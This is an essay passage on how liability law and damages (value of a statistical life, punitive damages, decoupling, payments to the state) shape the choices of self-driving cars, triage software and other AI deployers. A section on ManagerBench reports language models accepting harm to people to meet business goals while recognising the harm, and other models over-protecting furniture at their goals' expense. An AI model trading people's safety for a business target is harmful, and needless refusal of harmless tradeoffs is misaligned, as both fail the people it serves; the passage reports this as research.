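Buyers may influence a carmaker's choices more than liability does. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan report that 76 percent of the Americans in one survey thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet participants preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers, and they were less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required it to make that sacrifice.

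Suppose a company sells 100,000 cars a year and earns $2,000 on each. If a reputation for protecting passengers raised sales by 1 percent, the company would earn another $2m a year, enough to pay the damages for one extra pedestrian death in the two-manoeuvre example. Even if the damages for a pedestrian's death and a passenger's death were the same, only the passenger's safety would help sell the car.

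Geisslinger and colleagues tested how such a preference might affect other people by running their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and comparing it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk. In the most dangerous situations, both planners exposed their own car to similar estimated risks, but the selfish one exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much more. In the simulated crashes, harm to other road users was similar under both planners, though there were few crashes to compare. If the estimated risks are a better guide than those few crashes, a carmaker could protect other people with little added risk to its passengers.

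Courts may also treat autonomous systems more harshly than people. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 trial judges in the United States and Canada written cases about a taxi that hit a pedestrian. Glare from a mirrored building had confused either a human driver or the sensors of a self-driving car. The judges learned that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates. In one experiment, 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi and a woman who was jaywalking while looking at her phone. In the other, 436 judges set a pedestrian's compensation for pain and suffering. The judges assigned more fault to the self-driving taxi than to the human-driven one, and they awarded more for the same injury when the self-driving taxi was responsible.

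Even a small shift in fault can greatly change the damages a company owes. Suppose the woman's injuries are worth $1m. In a state where victims recover nothing if they are mostly at fault, she gets nothing if a judge assigns her 55 percent of the fault, but $550,000 if the judge assigns her 45 percent. If judges blame self-driving cars more, hitting careless pedestrians costs a company more, which gives it a reason to protect them.

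Higher awards for pain would do little to correct a price inversion. If judges added 20 percent to noneconomic damages when the vehicle is autonomous, the death in the two-manoeuvre example would cost $2.25m and the disabling injury $10.4m. The injury would still cost 4.6 times as much as the death, down from five times.

Other research that Rachlinski and Wistrich review suggests that people especially dislike machines that seem to choose who gets hurt. In one set of studies, participants thought it right to swerve and kill one person instead of five, whether a human or a car made the decision, but they held the car more responsible for the decision. A company could respond by designing its cars to brake in a straight line whenever a crash seemed unavoidable. That would be easier to defend in court than a deliberate swerve, even when the swerve would save lives.

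In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243m over a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot and reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction and hit two people beside a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury set compensatory damages at $129m and found Tesla a third at fault, so it owed about $43m of them. The other $200m was punitive damages. Punitive damages on that scale could outweigh any difference between what courts normally award for a death and for an injury. But they depend on how badly jurors think the company behaved, so a company cannot easily estimate them in advance for each kind of harm.

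### Handing control back to a human

The Miami jury assigned the other two-thirds of the fault to the driver. Designs that rely on a human to supervise or take over can therefore reduce a maker's liability without making anyone safer.

Suppose a car that keeps control in an emergency has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10m injury, for which its maker would pay in full. If the car instead hands control to a startled driver, the chance rises to 1.5 in 1,000, but a jury would assign two-thirds of the fault to the driver and the maker would pay only the remaining third.

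| | Keeps control | Hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of injury | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| Maker's share of damages | $10m | $3.33m |
| Maker's expected liability | $10,000 | $5,000 |

Handing over halves the maker's expected liability while making the injury 50 percent more likely. The maker would save money unless the handover at least tripled the risk. The saving would disappear if juries added $200m in punitive damages after one in every 60 injuries that followed a handover.

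Research on blame is consistent with this incentive, although the results vary. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite one experiment in which participants blamed the machine less than the human when the two shared control and both made mistakes. In another, participants blamed humans more than machines for a deadly crash. A smaller study found no difference. But when people read about a crash in which an automated system failed and a distracted driver did not step in, a bare majority thought the driver should bear full legal responsibility.

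After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company but did charge the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case suggests that a human behind the wheel can draw blame away from the company that designed the system, although it was a criminal prosecution rather than a suit for damages.

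A person may need up to 40 seconds to take over after a car's warning, according to a report that Rachlinski and Wistrich cite. In 2022, American safety regulators examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact. Software might also switch off because it finally detects a situation it cannot handle, so this does not show that Tesla designed the system to shift blame to the driver. Regulators have made such a tactic less useful by requiring companies to report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

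A triage program might recommend that a patient wait, then require a nurse to approve the decision. If the nurse has only ten seconds for each patient, the approval may prevent few mistakes but still give the hospital or the software's maker someone else to blame.

### Language models with business goals

Researchers can test language models more easily than they can test company planners, because they can give a model the same choice many times and change one detail. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) put models in charge of imaginary organisations in fields such as healthcare, insurance and transport. Each model had a business goal and two options, one of which met the goal but harmed people. In one case, a model running a farm could increase the harvest by accepting more minor injuries among the workers.

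The main test used 1,428 of these scenarios. Another 1,012 offered a similar choice, but the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. A sensible manager should avoid the harm to people but accept the damage to objects.

| Model | Chose not to harm people | Accepted damage to objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
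| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with unlimited reasoning | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

The models that most often protected people also tended to protect furniture at the expense of their goals. When Simhi and colleagues asked which option was more harmful, the models' answers matched human judgments, so the models that chose harm generally did so despite recognising it. All the models became more cautious when the harmful option affected 15 percent of people instead of 5 percent. Adding a sentence that stressed the goal's importance made some models choose harm more often, lowering their safety scores by more than ten percentage points.

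A claims agent told only that cutting costs is essential might therefore reject more treatments, even if it had no information about what a lawsuit would cost. But newer models have replaced all of those in the table and may behave differently.

Simhi and colleagues did not vary liability. Their scenarios described the harm as statistically small and hard to trace, which suggests that victims would struggle to sue, but they included no comparison scenario in which the company would have to pay. The physical harms were minor injuries and temporary illnesses, so the models never had to choose between a death and a disability.

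A direct test would keep the harm the same and change only the law. Researchers could tell a triage agent that it has one early appointment and two patients. If treatment is delayed, one patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and the other has the same chance of permanent disability. The researchers would tell the agent nothing about damages in some runs, set damages at $2m for the death and $10m for the disability in others, and reverse the two figures in the rest. If the agent usually gave the appointment to the patient at risk of death when it knew nothing about damages, but to the patient at risk of disability when damages for disability were higher, the damages would have changed which patient it protected.

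## Would charging the value of a statistical life correct the prices?

If a deployer weighs harms by what it pays for them, one remedy is to make the payments match how much people want to avoid each harm. The value of a statistical life (VSL) estimates this for death, and American officials use fractions of it for injuries. Charging these sums reverses the choice in the two-manoeuvre example, so the car risks the injury instead of the death. But one official method adds economic losses to these sums, which makes the death cheaper than the injury again.

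### How officials arrive at $14m

If 100,000 people would each pay $140 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $14m. This doesn't require any of them to have $14m or to agree to die for that amount.

Economists estimate such values from surveys that ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk, or from wages, by comparing the pay for dangerous and safe jobs. *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life* (Viscusi, 2000) gives the example of a worker who accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying for $500 a year, which implies a VSL of $5m. Real jobs also differ in skill, hours and comfort, so researchers have to separate the pay for danger from the pay for everything else.

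Both methods have weaknesses. People should be willing to pay about twice as much to remove twice the risk, but the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* reports that surveys have not consistently found this. Wage studies assume that workers know the risks and can choose between jobs. Posner and Sunstein cite one study in which Black workers received no significant extra pay for danger, implying a VSL of zero. These workers are much more likely to have had few better jobs to choose from than to have placed no value on their lives.

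The Department relies on wage studies. In 2013 it considered 15 that used a national count of deaths at work. It rejected six, including two with implausibly high values of about $22m and $36m, and averaged the other nine, which ranged from about $7m to $13m. The average was $9.1m in 2012 dollars. The Department updates this figure with the formula

VSL₁ = VSL₀ × (P₁/P₀) × (I₁/I₀)^ε

where P is the price level, I is real earnings, and ε is the percentage by which the VSL rises when real earnings rise by 1 percent. The Department sets ε at 1. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose by 3.23 percent and real earnings by 1.79 percent, which raised the VSL to $9.6m. Later updates by the U.S. Department of Transportation have brought it to the current $14.2m.

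A single figure for the value of a statistical life (VSL) is misleadingly precise. When the VSL was $9.6m, the US Department of Transportation told analysts to test values from $5.4m to $13.4m as well. The same proportions today would give a range of about $8m to $20m. Britain's Department for Transport, which has based its value on surveys instead of wages, uses a little over £2m.

American regulators once priced deaths much as courts do. In the early 1980s, the workplace safety agency OSHA proposed a rule on warning workers about hazardous chemicals. OSHA valued each life saved at the medical costs and lost earnings a death would cause, and the White House budget office objected that the rule would cost more than it was worth. Viscusi redid the analysis in 1982 using the VSL, which made the benefits about ten times as large. The government issued the rule the day after his report reached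 the White House.

By contrast, Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency will stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits. If officials then compare only the remaining dollar amounts, they will in effect value the health benefits at zero.

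### The swerve at official prices

The Department values an injury by multiplying the VSL by a fraction that depends on the injury's severity. It built the fractions from quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in perfect health as one and a year in poorer health as less than one. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), which the Department's truck and bus safety agency uses to assess new rules, still applies these fractions.

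| Severity | Fraction of VSL | Value at $14.2m |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.5m |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.8m |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.4m |
| Fatal | 1 | $14.2m |

Suppose the disabling injury in the two-manoeuvre example counts as critical. In round numbers, the death then costs $14m and the injury 0.6 of that, or $8.4m. But FMCSA also adds economic costs, such as medical care and lost productivity, to the fraction of the VSL. In the example, these come to $0.75m for the death and $8m for the injury. The two methods therefore rank the same pair of harms differently:

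| What the deployer pays | Expected liability for A (death) | Expected liability for B (injury) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $2,000 | $10,000 | A |
| VSL or a fraction of it | $14,000 | $8,400 | B |
| The same, plus economic losses | $14,750 | $16,400 | A |

Adding the economic losses brings the inversion back, but it is much smaller. The planner would switch to B once the death became about 1.1 times as likely as the injury, instead of five times. With this method, the death would cost more than an equally likely injury only if the VSL were above about $18m, near the top of the plausible range.

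FMCSA's method probably counts some losses twice. People who pay to avoid a risk of death are partly thinking of the income they would lose, and Viscusi notes that the VSL covers financial losses as well as others. But they have no reason to include the cost of nursing care if an insurer or the state would pay for it. Suppose care makes up $5m of the injury's $8m in economic losses, and lost earnings the other $3m. Adding only the care brings the injury to $13.4m, still below $14m for the death. The choice between A and B can therefore depend on whether lost earnings are added separately.

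Other choices are less sensitive to the method. In the earlier example of a fleet that drives slightly closer to cyclists, the deployer saved $2.7m a year by causing 3.65 extra deaths and preventing one disabling injury. If it were charged the VSL for each death and 0.6 of the VSL for the injury, the extra deaths would cost it $51.1m and preventing the injury would save it $8.4m, so driving closer would lose it $42.7m a year. If economic losses were added to both charges, the loss would still be about $37m.

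A single VSL would also remove most of the differences in liability between victims. Under the financial-loss rule, the five-year-old's death cost $15,000 and the 40-year-old parent's $1.39m. At the VSL, each would cost $14m, so the child would no longer be the cheapest person for a planner to hit.

However, the fractions may undervalue long disability. Each is an average for everyone whose worst injury has the same severity rating, and a patient who largely recovers in two years may have the same rating as one who needs care for 50. If the disabling injury in the example were rated severe instead of critical, its price would be about $3.7m, less than half of the survivor's economic losses. A deployer that paid only this amount would not spend $5,000 on a sensor that removed the 1 in 1,000 chance of the injury, but it would under ordinary damages of $10m.

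Viscusi raises a related problem with experts who multiply the VSL by a happiness score. If an injury lowers someone's score from 9 to 4.5, an expert might claim half the VSL. But the lower score is no evidence that the person would consider the injury as bad as an even chance of death. Quality-adjusted life-years at least compare poor health with death directly. Even so, using a fraction of 0.6 assumes that an injury is as bad as a 60 percent chance of dying, and people with the same injury may disagree widely about that.

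### Deterring a death and compensating for it

Posner and Sunstein want courts to charge defendants for what the victim loses by dying. When they wrote, only five states allowed this: Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico. In a sample of 2001 cases from the 75 largest US counties, the median award for a death was $961,000 and the mean was about $3.8m. Most regulators then valued a life at $5m to $6.5m. Posner and Sunstein estimate that their reforms would at least double average damages for wrongful death.

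Like Arlen, they start from what people would accept or pay before anyone is hurt. Let R be the amount a person would pay to avoid a risk, and q the probability that the risk kills them. An injurer who paid R to everyone exposed to the risk would bear its full cost, but courts can't identify all those people or arrange the payments. Courts can reach the same result by charging the injurer R/q for each death. If people would pay $600 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, the charge is $6m per death, and the injurer expects to pay $600 for each person it exposes.

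Posner and Sunstein would add the family's losses, because they doubt that people fully allow for these when deciding what to pay for their own safety. They very roughly estimate the loss from a spouse's death at $500,000, based on a study which found that a widowed person would need an extra $100,000 a year to be as happy as a married one, and on an assumption that the loss lasts five years. Adding $500,000 to the price of the death in the two-manoeuvre example would bring it to $15.25m including economic losses, still less than the injury's $16.4m.

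Posner and Sunstein also see a problem with letting courts and regulators use different values. Courts do more to control the risks of driving, while regulators do more to control the risks of short flights. If courts assign a lower dollar value to a pedestrian's death than regulators assign to the death of someone on the ground in a plane crash, driving becomes artificially cheap and some people will drive when they should fly. Posner and Sunstein think a shared number would be better, even if officials had to choose it somewhat arbitrarily from the reasonable range, and they suggest a federal commission to recommend one.

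But Posner and Sunstein do not want the same value for everybody. They think agencies and courts should adjust it to the people at risk, and their theory implies a higher value for the rich, who will pay more for safety. For a deployer, this would bring back the problem with damages based on income. If the VSL rose in proportion to income, killing someone from the district where people average $120,000 a year would cost three times as much as killing someone from the district where they average $40,000. Under ordinary damages, the disabling injury in that example cost only 1.9 times as much in the richer district. Posner and Sunstein's case for counting the loss of life doesn't depend on this adjustment, so a legislature could adopt a single value and still accept the rest of their argument.

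Viscusi, who did much to bring the VSL into government, objects to using it for compensation. If a product had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing its buyer, few people would pay $500 more for it so that their heirs would receive $5m if they died. But if courts always awarded $5m for such a death, the maker would add the expected cost of $500 to the price, in effect making every buyer purchase this insurance. Viscusi therefore considers the VSL a sound guide to how much safety a company should provide but a poor one for setting a family's compensation.

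This objection applies better to a driverless taxi's passengers than to the pedestrians around it. Passengers pay for the insurance through their fares, while pedestrians pay nothing. The expected cost of a pedestrian's death belongs in the fare because the ride causes the risk. The problem also arises only if the family keeps the whole award. Posner and Sunstein describe an alternative in which the victim's life insurer collects the damages. Because the insurer would recover $6m for each wrongful death, it could cut premiums by $600 for people exposed to the 1 in 10,000 risk, which would compensate them while they are alive. This would work only if most of those people had life insurance, and many pedestrians, including nearly all children, do not.

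Viscusi would use the VSL to decide whether a company was careless. With a VSL of $5m, a company would be careless to skip a safety measure that costs $3m per death prevented, but not one that costs $8m. This would give courts a consistent way to compare the two manoeuvres. If a court valued the harm from A at $14m and the harm from B at $8.4m, it could find that B was the reasonable choice, and a negligence rule would then make B cheaper for the deployer too.

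However, a good standard of care has little effect when a company can cheaply ignore it. At a VSL of $14m, a $10,000 sensor that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is worth buying. But a company that would pay only $2m if the death occurred saves $8,000 on average by leaving the sensor out.

Viscusi answers that regulators may already provide enough deterrence. Where they do not, he suggests that the value of a statistical life could be an upper limit on punitive damages. In the sensor example, $12m in punitive damages would raise the payment for the death from $2m to $14m, and the company would buy the sensor. Punitive damages up to this limit would work less well as a routine charge, because companies cannot easily predict them.

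### Whose wealth should count?

The value of a statistical life is based on how much of their own money people would pay to reduce their risk of death. A poor person may value being alive as much as a rich person does but pay less to avoid the same risk, because they have more urgent uses for each dollar. Pressman (2021), in *Hedonic-Loss Damages That Optimally Deter*, argues that damages should instead depend on what money is worth to the injurer.

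Suppose two victims would each lose 1,000 units of happiness by dying. The poorer one would give up $2,000 for a unit and the richer one $20,000. Damages based on their own willingness to pay would be $2m and $20m for the same loss of happiness. If the injurer would give up $5,000 for a unit, damages under Pressman's approach would be $5m in both cases. The injurer would then lose about as much happiness as either victim did, as long as the injurer would still give up about $5,000 for a unit after such a large payment.

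A single national VSL solves half of this problem, because the victim's wealth no longer affects the price, but it still ignores the injurer's wealth. A $14m payment would ruin most drivers but might barely affect the owner of a large fleet. Pressman's method would charge a rich individual more than a poor one for the same death, but it is hard to apply to a company because a company has no happiness to lose. A court might look at the shareholders' wealth instead, but they could include both a pension fund for retired teachers and a billionaire founder.

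That could also give companies a new way to lower the price of a death. If the calculation depended on the owners' wealth, a deployer could put its vehicles in a subsidiary owned by less wealthy people. Using one conversion rate for all companies would prevent this, but it would again produce a fixed sum, much like a national VSL.

Another objection is that people at risk of dying may spend more on their own safety than is good for society. *Risk of Death* (Porat and Tabbach, 2010) describes a seriously ill man with no family, $4m in savings and a 40 percent chance of survival. He pays $500,000 for an operation that raises his chance to 50 percent. Dividing the price by the reduction in risk suggests that his life is worth $5m. Porat and Tabbach assume that he values life itself at only $1m, and give two reasons for the difference.

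He does not care what happens to his money after he dies. Since he has a 50 percent chance of dying even with the operation, paying $500,000 feels to him like paying $250,000. As in Porat's argument about rich pedestrians, he also wants to survive partly so that he can spend the remaining $3.5m, which somebody else will enjoy if he dies. On Porat and Tabbach's account, society gains only 10 percent of $1m from the operation, or $100,000.

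They imagine a "reverse insurer" that would pay the man while he lived in return for inheriting his assets. With such a contract, he would no longer treat money left at his death as worthless, and he would himself decline to pay more than $100,000 for the operation. Annuities already work similarly.

One of the two effects hardly matters for driverless cars. A person who pays to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death will almost certainly be alive to miss the money, so the discount on the price of safety is tiny. The other effect, the wish to go on enjoying one's wealth, influences payments for small risks as well as large ones. Porat and Tabbach conclude that damages for death should not depend on the victim's wealth, which supports a single value but also suggests that $14m is too high. Their calculation doesn't show by how much, because it leaves out the value of a person's life to relatives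 and friends.

A lower VSL would not change the ranking if the law charged only the VSL and its fractions. With a VSL of $7m, the death would cost $7m and the injury $4.2m. But with economic losses added, the death would cost $7.75m and the injury $12.2m. The planner would then accept almost 1.6 times as much risk of death as of injury.

### Small risks and known patients

The VSL works best for small risks spread over many people. The Department assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk would pay $5,000 to remove a 5 in 10,000 risk, but warns that this assumption fails once the payments take up a large part of a person's income. According to Viscusi, people can pay less per unit of risk when the risk is very large, because they run out of money. The amount they would demand to accept the risk rises, and perhaps no sum would be enough for certain death.

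The VSL works well for choices about how closely a fleet passes cyclists. Each pass in the earlier example adds a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist, which is worth 14 cents at $14m. A triage program may face much larger risks. If delaying a scan raises a patient's chance of dying by 30 percentage points, the VSL prices the delay at $4.2m. Few patients could pay that to be seen sooner, and many would refuse to wait even if offered twice as much. A hospital could still use the figure to treat patients consistently, but it couldn't claim that the patients' own choices support it.

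People also care more about someone they can identify than about a death they can only predict. Viscusi observes that beached whales often get more attention than human lives that a safety measure might save. A company designing a car sees a cost per vehicle and a small chance of death, while a jury sees one dead person and a cheap part that would have saved them. Fitting a $10 part to 10 million cars costs $100m. At $14m per life, that is worthwhile if the part prevents at least eight deaths, but not if it would have prevented only the one before the jury.

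The jury's reaction has some moral force, since most people would spend far more than $14m to rescue a trapped miner. But if deployers used a higher value for people they could identify, a hospital might spend heavily on one patient in the news and neglect a software change that would save several others. The VSL treats the deaths of identifiable and unidentifiable victims alike, which may be an advantage in an objective that covers thousands of patients.

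### Deaths, years of life and poor countries

Officials must also decide whether to value lives, years of life, or both. The Department uses one value per death, whatever the victim's age or income. In its 2003 guidance, which Posner and Sunstein quote, the White House budget office asks agencies to consider valuing years of life as well. If a typical person saved has 40 years left, a VSL of $14m works out at $350,000 per year of life.

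The US Consumer Product Safety Commission tried a third approach in 2024, when it adopted guidance that valued a child's death at $26m in sensitivity tests, twice the value for an adult. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

Suppose a car must hit either the five-year-old, who has 60 years left, or two people of 75, who have eight years left each. All would die. The three conventions give different answers:

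| Convention | Cost of hitting the child | Cost of hitting the two older people |
|---|---|---|
| $14m per death | $14m | $28m |
| Double value for a child | $28m | $28m |
| $350,000 per year of life | $21m | $5.6m |

A planner would hit the child under the first rule and the older people under the last. The budget office recommended a higher value per year of life for older people, partly because they may have savings to spend on their health. In this example, each of their years would have to be worth nearly four times as much as one of the child's to change the result.

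Neither adjustment for age has lasted in American regulation. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for people over 65 in its analysis of an air pollution plan, and the outcry was so strong that agencies have avoided the practice since. The Commission dropped the double value for children partly because the supporting research consisted of four surveys, none of them about accidents involving consumer products, and some of the differences they found between adults and children could have been due to chance. It also thought it arbitrary for the value of a life to halve on someone's 18th birthday. These are reasons to doubt that the right ratio is exactly two, but they don't establish that it is one.

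Income creates a similar problem between countries. The Department's guidance cites research by Ted Miller, who found that VSLs across countries rose roughly in proportion to income, which implies an ε of about 1. Other estimates of ε range from about 0.5 to 1.6. If the VSL in the United States is $14m, the VSL in a country where people earn a tenth as much would be about $3.9m with an ε of 0.55, $1.4m with an ε of 1, and $0.44m with an ε of 1.5.

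With the middle figure, a company choosing where to test unfinished driving software could accept up to ten times as many deaths in the poorer country for the same bill. Charging the American value everywhere would remove that incentive. But it could require a local bus company to spend $10m to prevent one death, and raise fares to cover it, when its passengers would rather spend the money on food or medicine.

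## Which changes to damages would remove the distortions?

A legislature that wanted to raise what a deployer pays for a death to $14m would need a legal way to do it. Economists and lawyers have proposed several, mostly to solve other problems, such as injurers who escape lawsuits or cannot pay. To correct the two-manoeuvre example, a rule must make the death (A) cost the deployer more than the disabling injury (B). To correct the rare-disaster example, it must make design X, which has a small chance of a $1bn disaster, cost more than design Y, which has more frequent but much smaller accidents.

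### Multiplying every award

Tripling both awards raises expected liability from $2,000 to $6,000 for A and from $10,000 to $30,000 for B. The deployer will take more care, and will now pay $5,000, for example, for a sensor that removes the 1 in 1,000 chance of a death. But when the car has to swerve, it still chooses A, because a death still costs the deployer a fifth as much as the injury.

Tripling damages can make the rare-disaster example worse. If the deployer can be made to pay at most $50m, X still costs it $500 a year, while the cost of Y rises from $5,000 to $15,000.

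A more careful version sets the multiplier according to the chance of escaping liability. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should generally award punitive damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The court divides the ordinary award by the probability that the injurer will have to pay it, as with the makers of defective bolts.

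This multiplier differs between harms, so it can change their ranking. Suppose half of wrongful deaths lead to payment, compared with nine in ten disabling injuries. Expected liability is then $1,000 for A and $9,000 for B. Doubling the award for death and raising the award for injury by a ninth brings these back to $2,000 and $10,000. The planner will now accept five times as much risk of death as of injury, instead of nine times as much. The multiplier corrects for harms that don't lead to payment, but not for the low award for death.

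Courts generally require reprehensible conduct before they award punitive damages. Calandrillo (2012) sees no economic basis for this, because an injurer who escapes liability by luck has as little reason to take care as one who escapes by deceit. He also warns that enormous awards for merely offensive behaviour can cause too much caution and raise prices. By his reasoning, a hospital whose triage program delayed care for patients who seldom sue could owe punitive damages even if nobody intended the delays.

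Rhee argues in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages* that the main problem with punitive damages is the occasional huge, unpredictable award, which a theory concerned only with escaped liability ignores. A multiplier that a legislature fixed in advance would be more predictable than an award driven by a jury's anger. But officials would have to estimate how many injuries never led to a claim, which is difficult when patients don't know that a program delayed their treatment.

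### Charging only for the shortfall

With a top-up charge, the deployer pays extra only when the damages award (W) is less than the harm in money (H), and the difference, H − W, goes to a public fund. At the official American value of about $14m per death, a death with $2m in damages carries a top-up of about $12m. The disabling injury is worth $8.4m on the official scale, less than the $10m the deployer already pays in damages, so it carries no top-up.

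| | A: death | B: disabling injury |
|---|---|---|
| Damages to the victim's side | $2m | $10m |
| Top-up to a public fund | $12m | $0 |
| Expected liability | $14,000 | $10,000 |

The planner now chooses B and switches back to A only if the death becomes less than about 70 percent as likely as the injury. But if officials added economic losses to these values, A would again be cheaper.

The top-up also reduces the difference in cost between one victim's death and another's. If it fills the gap exactly, the five-year-old's death and the 40-year-old parent's death both cost $14m. A flat charge of $12m per death, added to damages, would be simpler and nearly as effective. The child's death would cost $12.02m and the parent's $13.39m, so a planner would accept about 11 percent more risk of killing the child than of killing the parent, instead of about 90 times as much.

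Damages for injuries are harder to equalise. In the two-district example, damages were $3.4m in the richer district and $1.8m in the poorer one. If officials valued the injury at $3.7m, top-ups would raise both to that figure, and the delivery company would no longer have a reason to send every van through the poorer district. If they valued it at $2.5m, only the poorer victim's injury would qualify for a top-up, leaving a gap of $0.9m.

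Paying the top-up to a fund avoids giving families millions of dollars in insurance that, on Viscusi's argument, few people would choose to buy. Economists call this separation "decoupling", because the injurer pays one sum and the victim receives another. Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, show that it can also save legal costs. In their model, an injurer chooses a level of care c to minimise

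c + p(c)F(x)(y + b)

where p(c) is the probability of an accident, x is what the victim receives, F(x) is the probability that the victim sues, y is what the injurer pays, and b is the injurer's cost of going to trial. A higher payment y makes the injurer more careful. A lower award x makes fewer victims sue, which makes the injurer less careful. A court can raise one and lower the other until care is back where it started, with fewer lawsuits.

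Suppose 80 of every 100 victims sue for $100,000. The injurer then pays an average of $80,000 per accident, not counting its legal costs. If the payment rises to $160,000 and the award falls until only 50 victims sue, the average is still $80,000, but there are 30 fewer lawsuits. Polinsky and Che conclude that the injurer's payment should be as high as possible. The victim's award could be lower than the payment or, when the harm is very large, higher, in which case the government would make up the difference.

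Some states already split punitive damages this way. When Polinsky and Che wrote, plaintiffs kept 67 percent in Colorado, 40 percent in Florida and, in some cases, 25 percent in Iowa. The rest went to public funds.

Out-of-court settlements could defeat the top-up. If a family expects $2m at trial and a deployer expects to pay $14m, both are better off settling for $5m, which leaves the fund with nothing. A's expected liability would then be $5,000, and the planner would choose A again. In Polinsky and Che's model, the victim makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, so the family would get nearly the whole $14m. That would preserve deterrence, but real companies bargain harder. The state could charge the top-up on settlements too. Polinsky and Che note that courts can sometimes monitor settlements, as they do in class actions.

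*Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?* (Choi and Sanchirico, 2004) disputes the claim that decoupling saves legal costs, because the amount at stake affects how hard each side fights. A deployer facing a $14m payment will spend more on lawyers than one facing $2m, while a family that can win only $2m has no more to spend than before. If the deployer wins more cases as a result, A becomes cheaper. This is less of a problem if the charge follows automatically from a recorded death, as in one proposal for autonomous vehicles.

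### Paying the state instead of the victim

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2020) proposes strict liability with all damages paid to the state. He argues that ordinary strict liability would leave accident risks about the same as they would be with no liability.

Suppose two driverless cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. The crash costs society $50,000, but an owner bears the full amount only if the state collects the damages:

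| Rule | Owner's uncompensated loss | Owner's payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the other owner | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

If a $400 safety feature removes a 1 in 100 chance of this crash, it prevents $500 of expected harm. The feature saves the owner only $250 under either of the first two rules but $500 under the third, so the owner buys it only under the third.

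Making manufacturers liable to the other owner doesn't help. Shavell expects them to recover their payments through a fee per mile, so the fee still leaves each owner bearing $25,000 per crash. If the manufacturer pays the state instead, the owner bears both the fee and the uncompensated loss, again totaling $50,000. The owner then has the right incentive to demand a safer car and drive fewer miles.

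Shavell prefers this rule to negligence partly because courts know too little about complex machines. A judge might struggle to decide whether a car's sensors should detect black ice or how thoroughly a company should test a new material. Under strict liability, the company makes those decisions itself and pays if they turn out badly. Operators of large fleets would also have reason to consider the route, the weather and the time of day.

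However, Shavell's rule changes who receives the money but leaves the relative prices of different harms the same. If the state charged ordinary damages, A would still cost $2,000 and B $10,000. The state could charge $14m for a death without enriching the victim's relatives, but it would have to choose that figure separately. The problem of owners compensating each other also mostly doesn't arise when a car hits a pedestrian, because the company has no injury of its own to collect for.

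One objection is that victims receive nothing from the injurer. Shavell replies that people can insure themselves more cheaply than courts can compensate them. That is plausible for a damaged car, but an uninsured pedestrian who needs $8m for care and lost income would depend on public support.

The rule also gives everyone involved a reason to hide an accident. If the two owners above kept quiet, they would save $50,000 between them. Shavell thinks the state can prevent this by requiring automatic reports from vehicles that continuously record their movements. He is unsure about using the rule for other accidents, where concealment is easier. A triage program's records might show that a patient who died had waited six hours, but not that the wait caused the death, and the family would have no financial reason to investigate.

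### Giving credit for the risk avoided

The remedies so far raise some or all payments, but Porat argues that negligence damages are sometimes too high when someone makes the wrong choice between two risks. In his example, a doctor can choose between two equally useful treatments. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $50,000 of harm to the patient's left arm, an expected harm of $500. The other has a 1 percent chance of causing $40,000 of harm to the right arm, an expected harm of $400. A doctor who carelessly chooses the first adds only $100 of expected harm but faces expected liability of $500.

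Over 100 such mistakes, on average one patient suffers the $50,000 injury and another avoids a $40,000 injury. The doctor causes a net $10,000 of harm but pays $50,000, five times as much. Under Porat's offsetting-risks principle, the court would subtract the avoided risk and award $10,000.

The excess matters because courts make mistakes. Suppose the safer treatment costs $150 more, so the riskier one is the better choice overall. If there is a 40 percent chance that a court would wrongly call the riskier treatment negligent, the doctor faces $200 in expected liability and orders the safer one. With the offset, expected liability falls to $40, which is less than the $150 difference in cost, so the doctor orders the riskier treatment.

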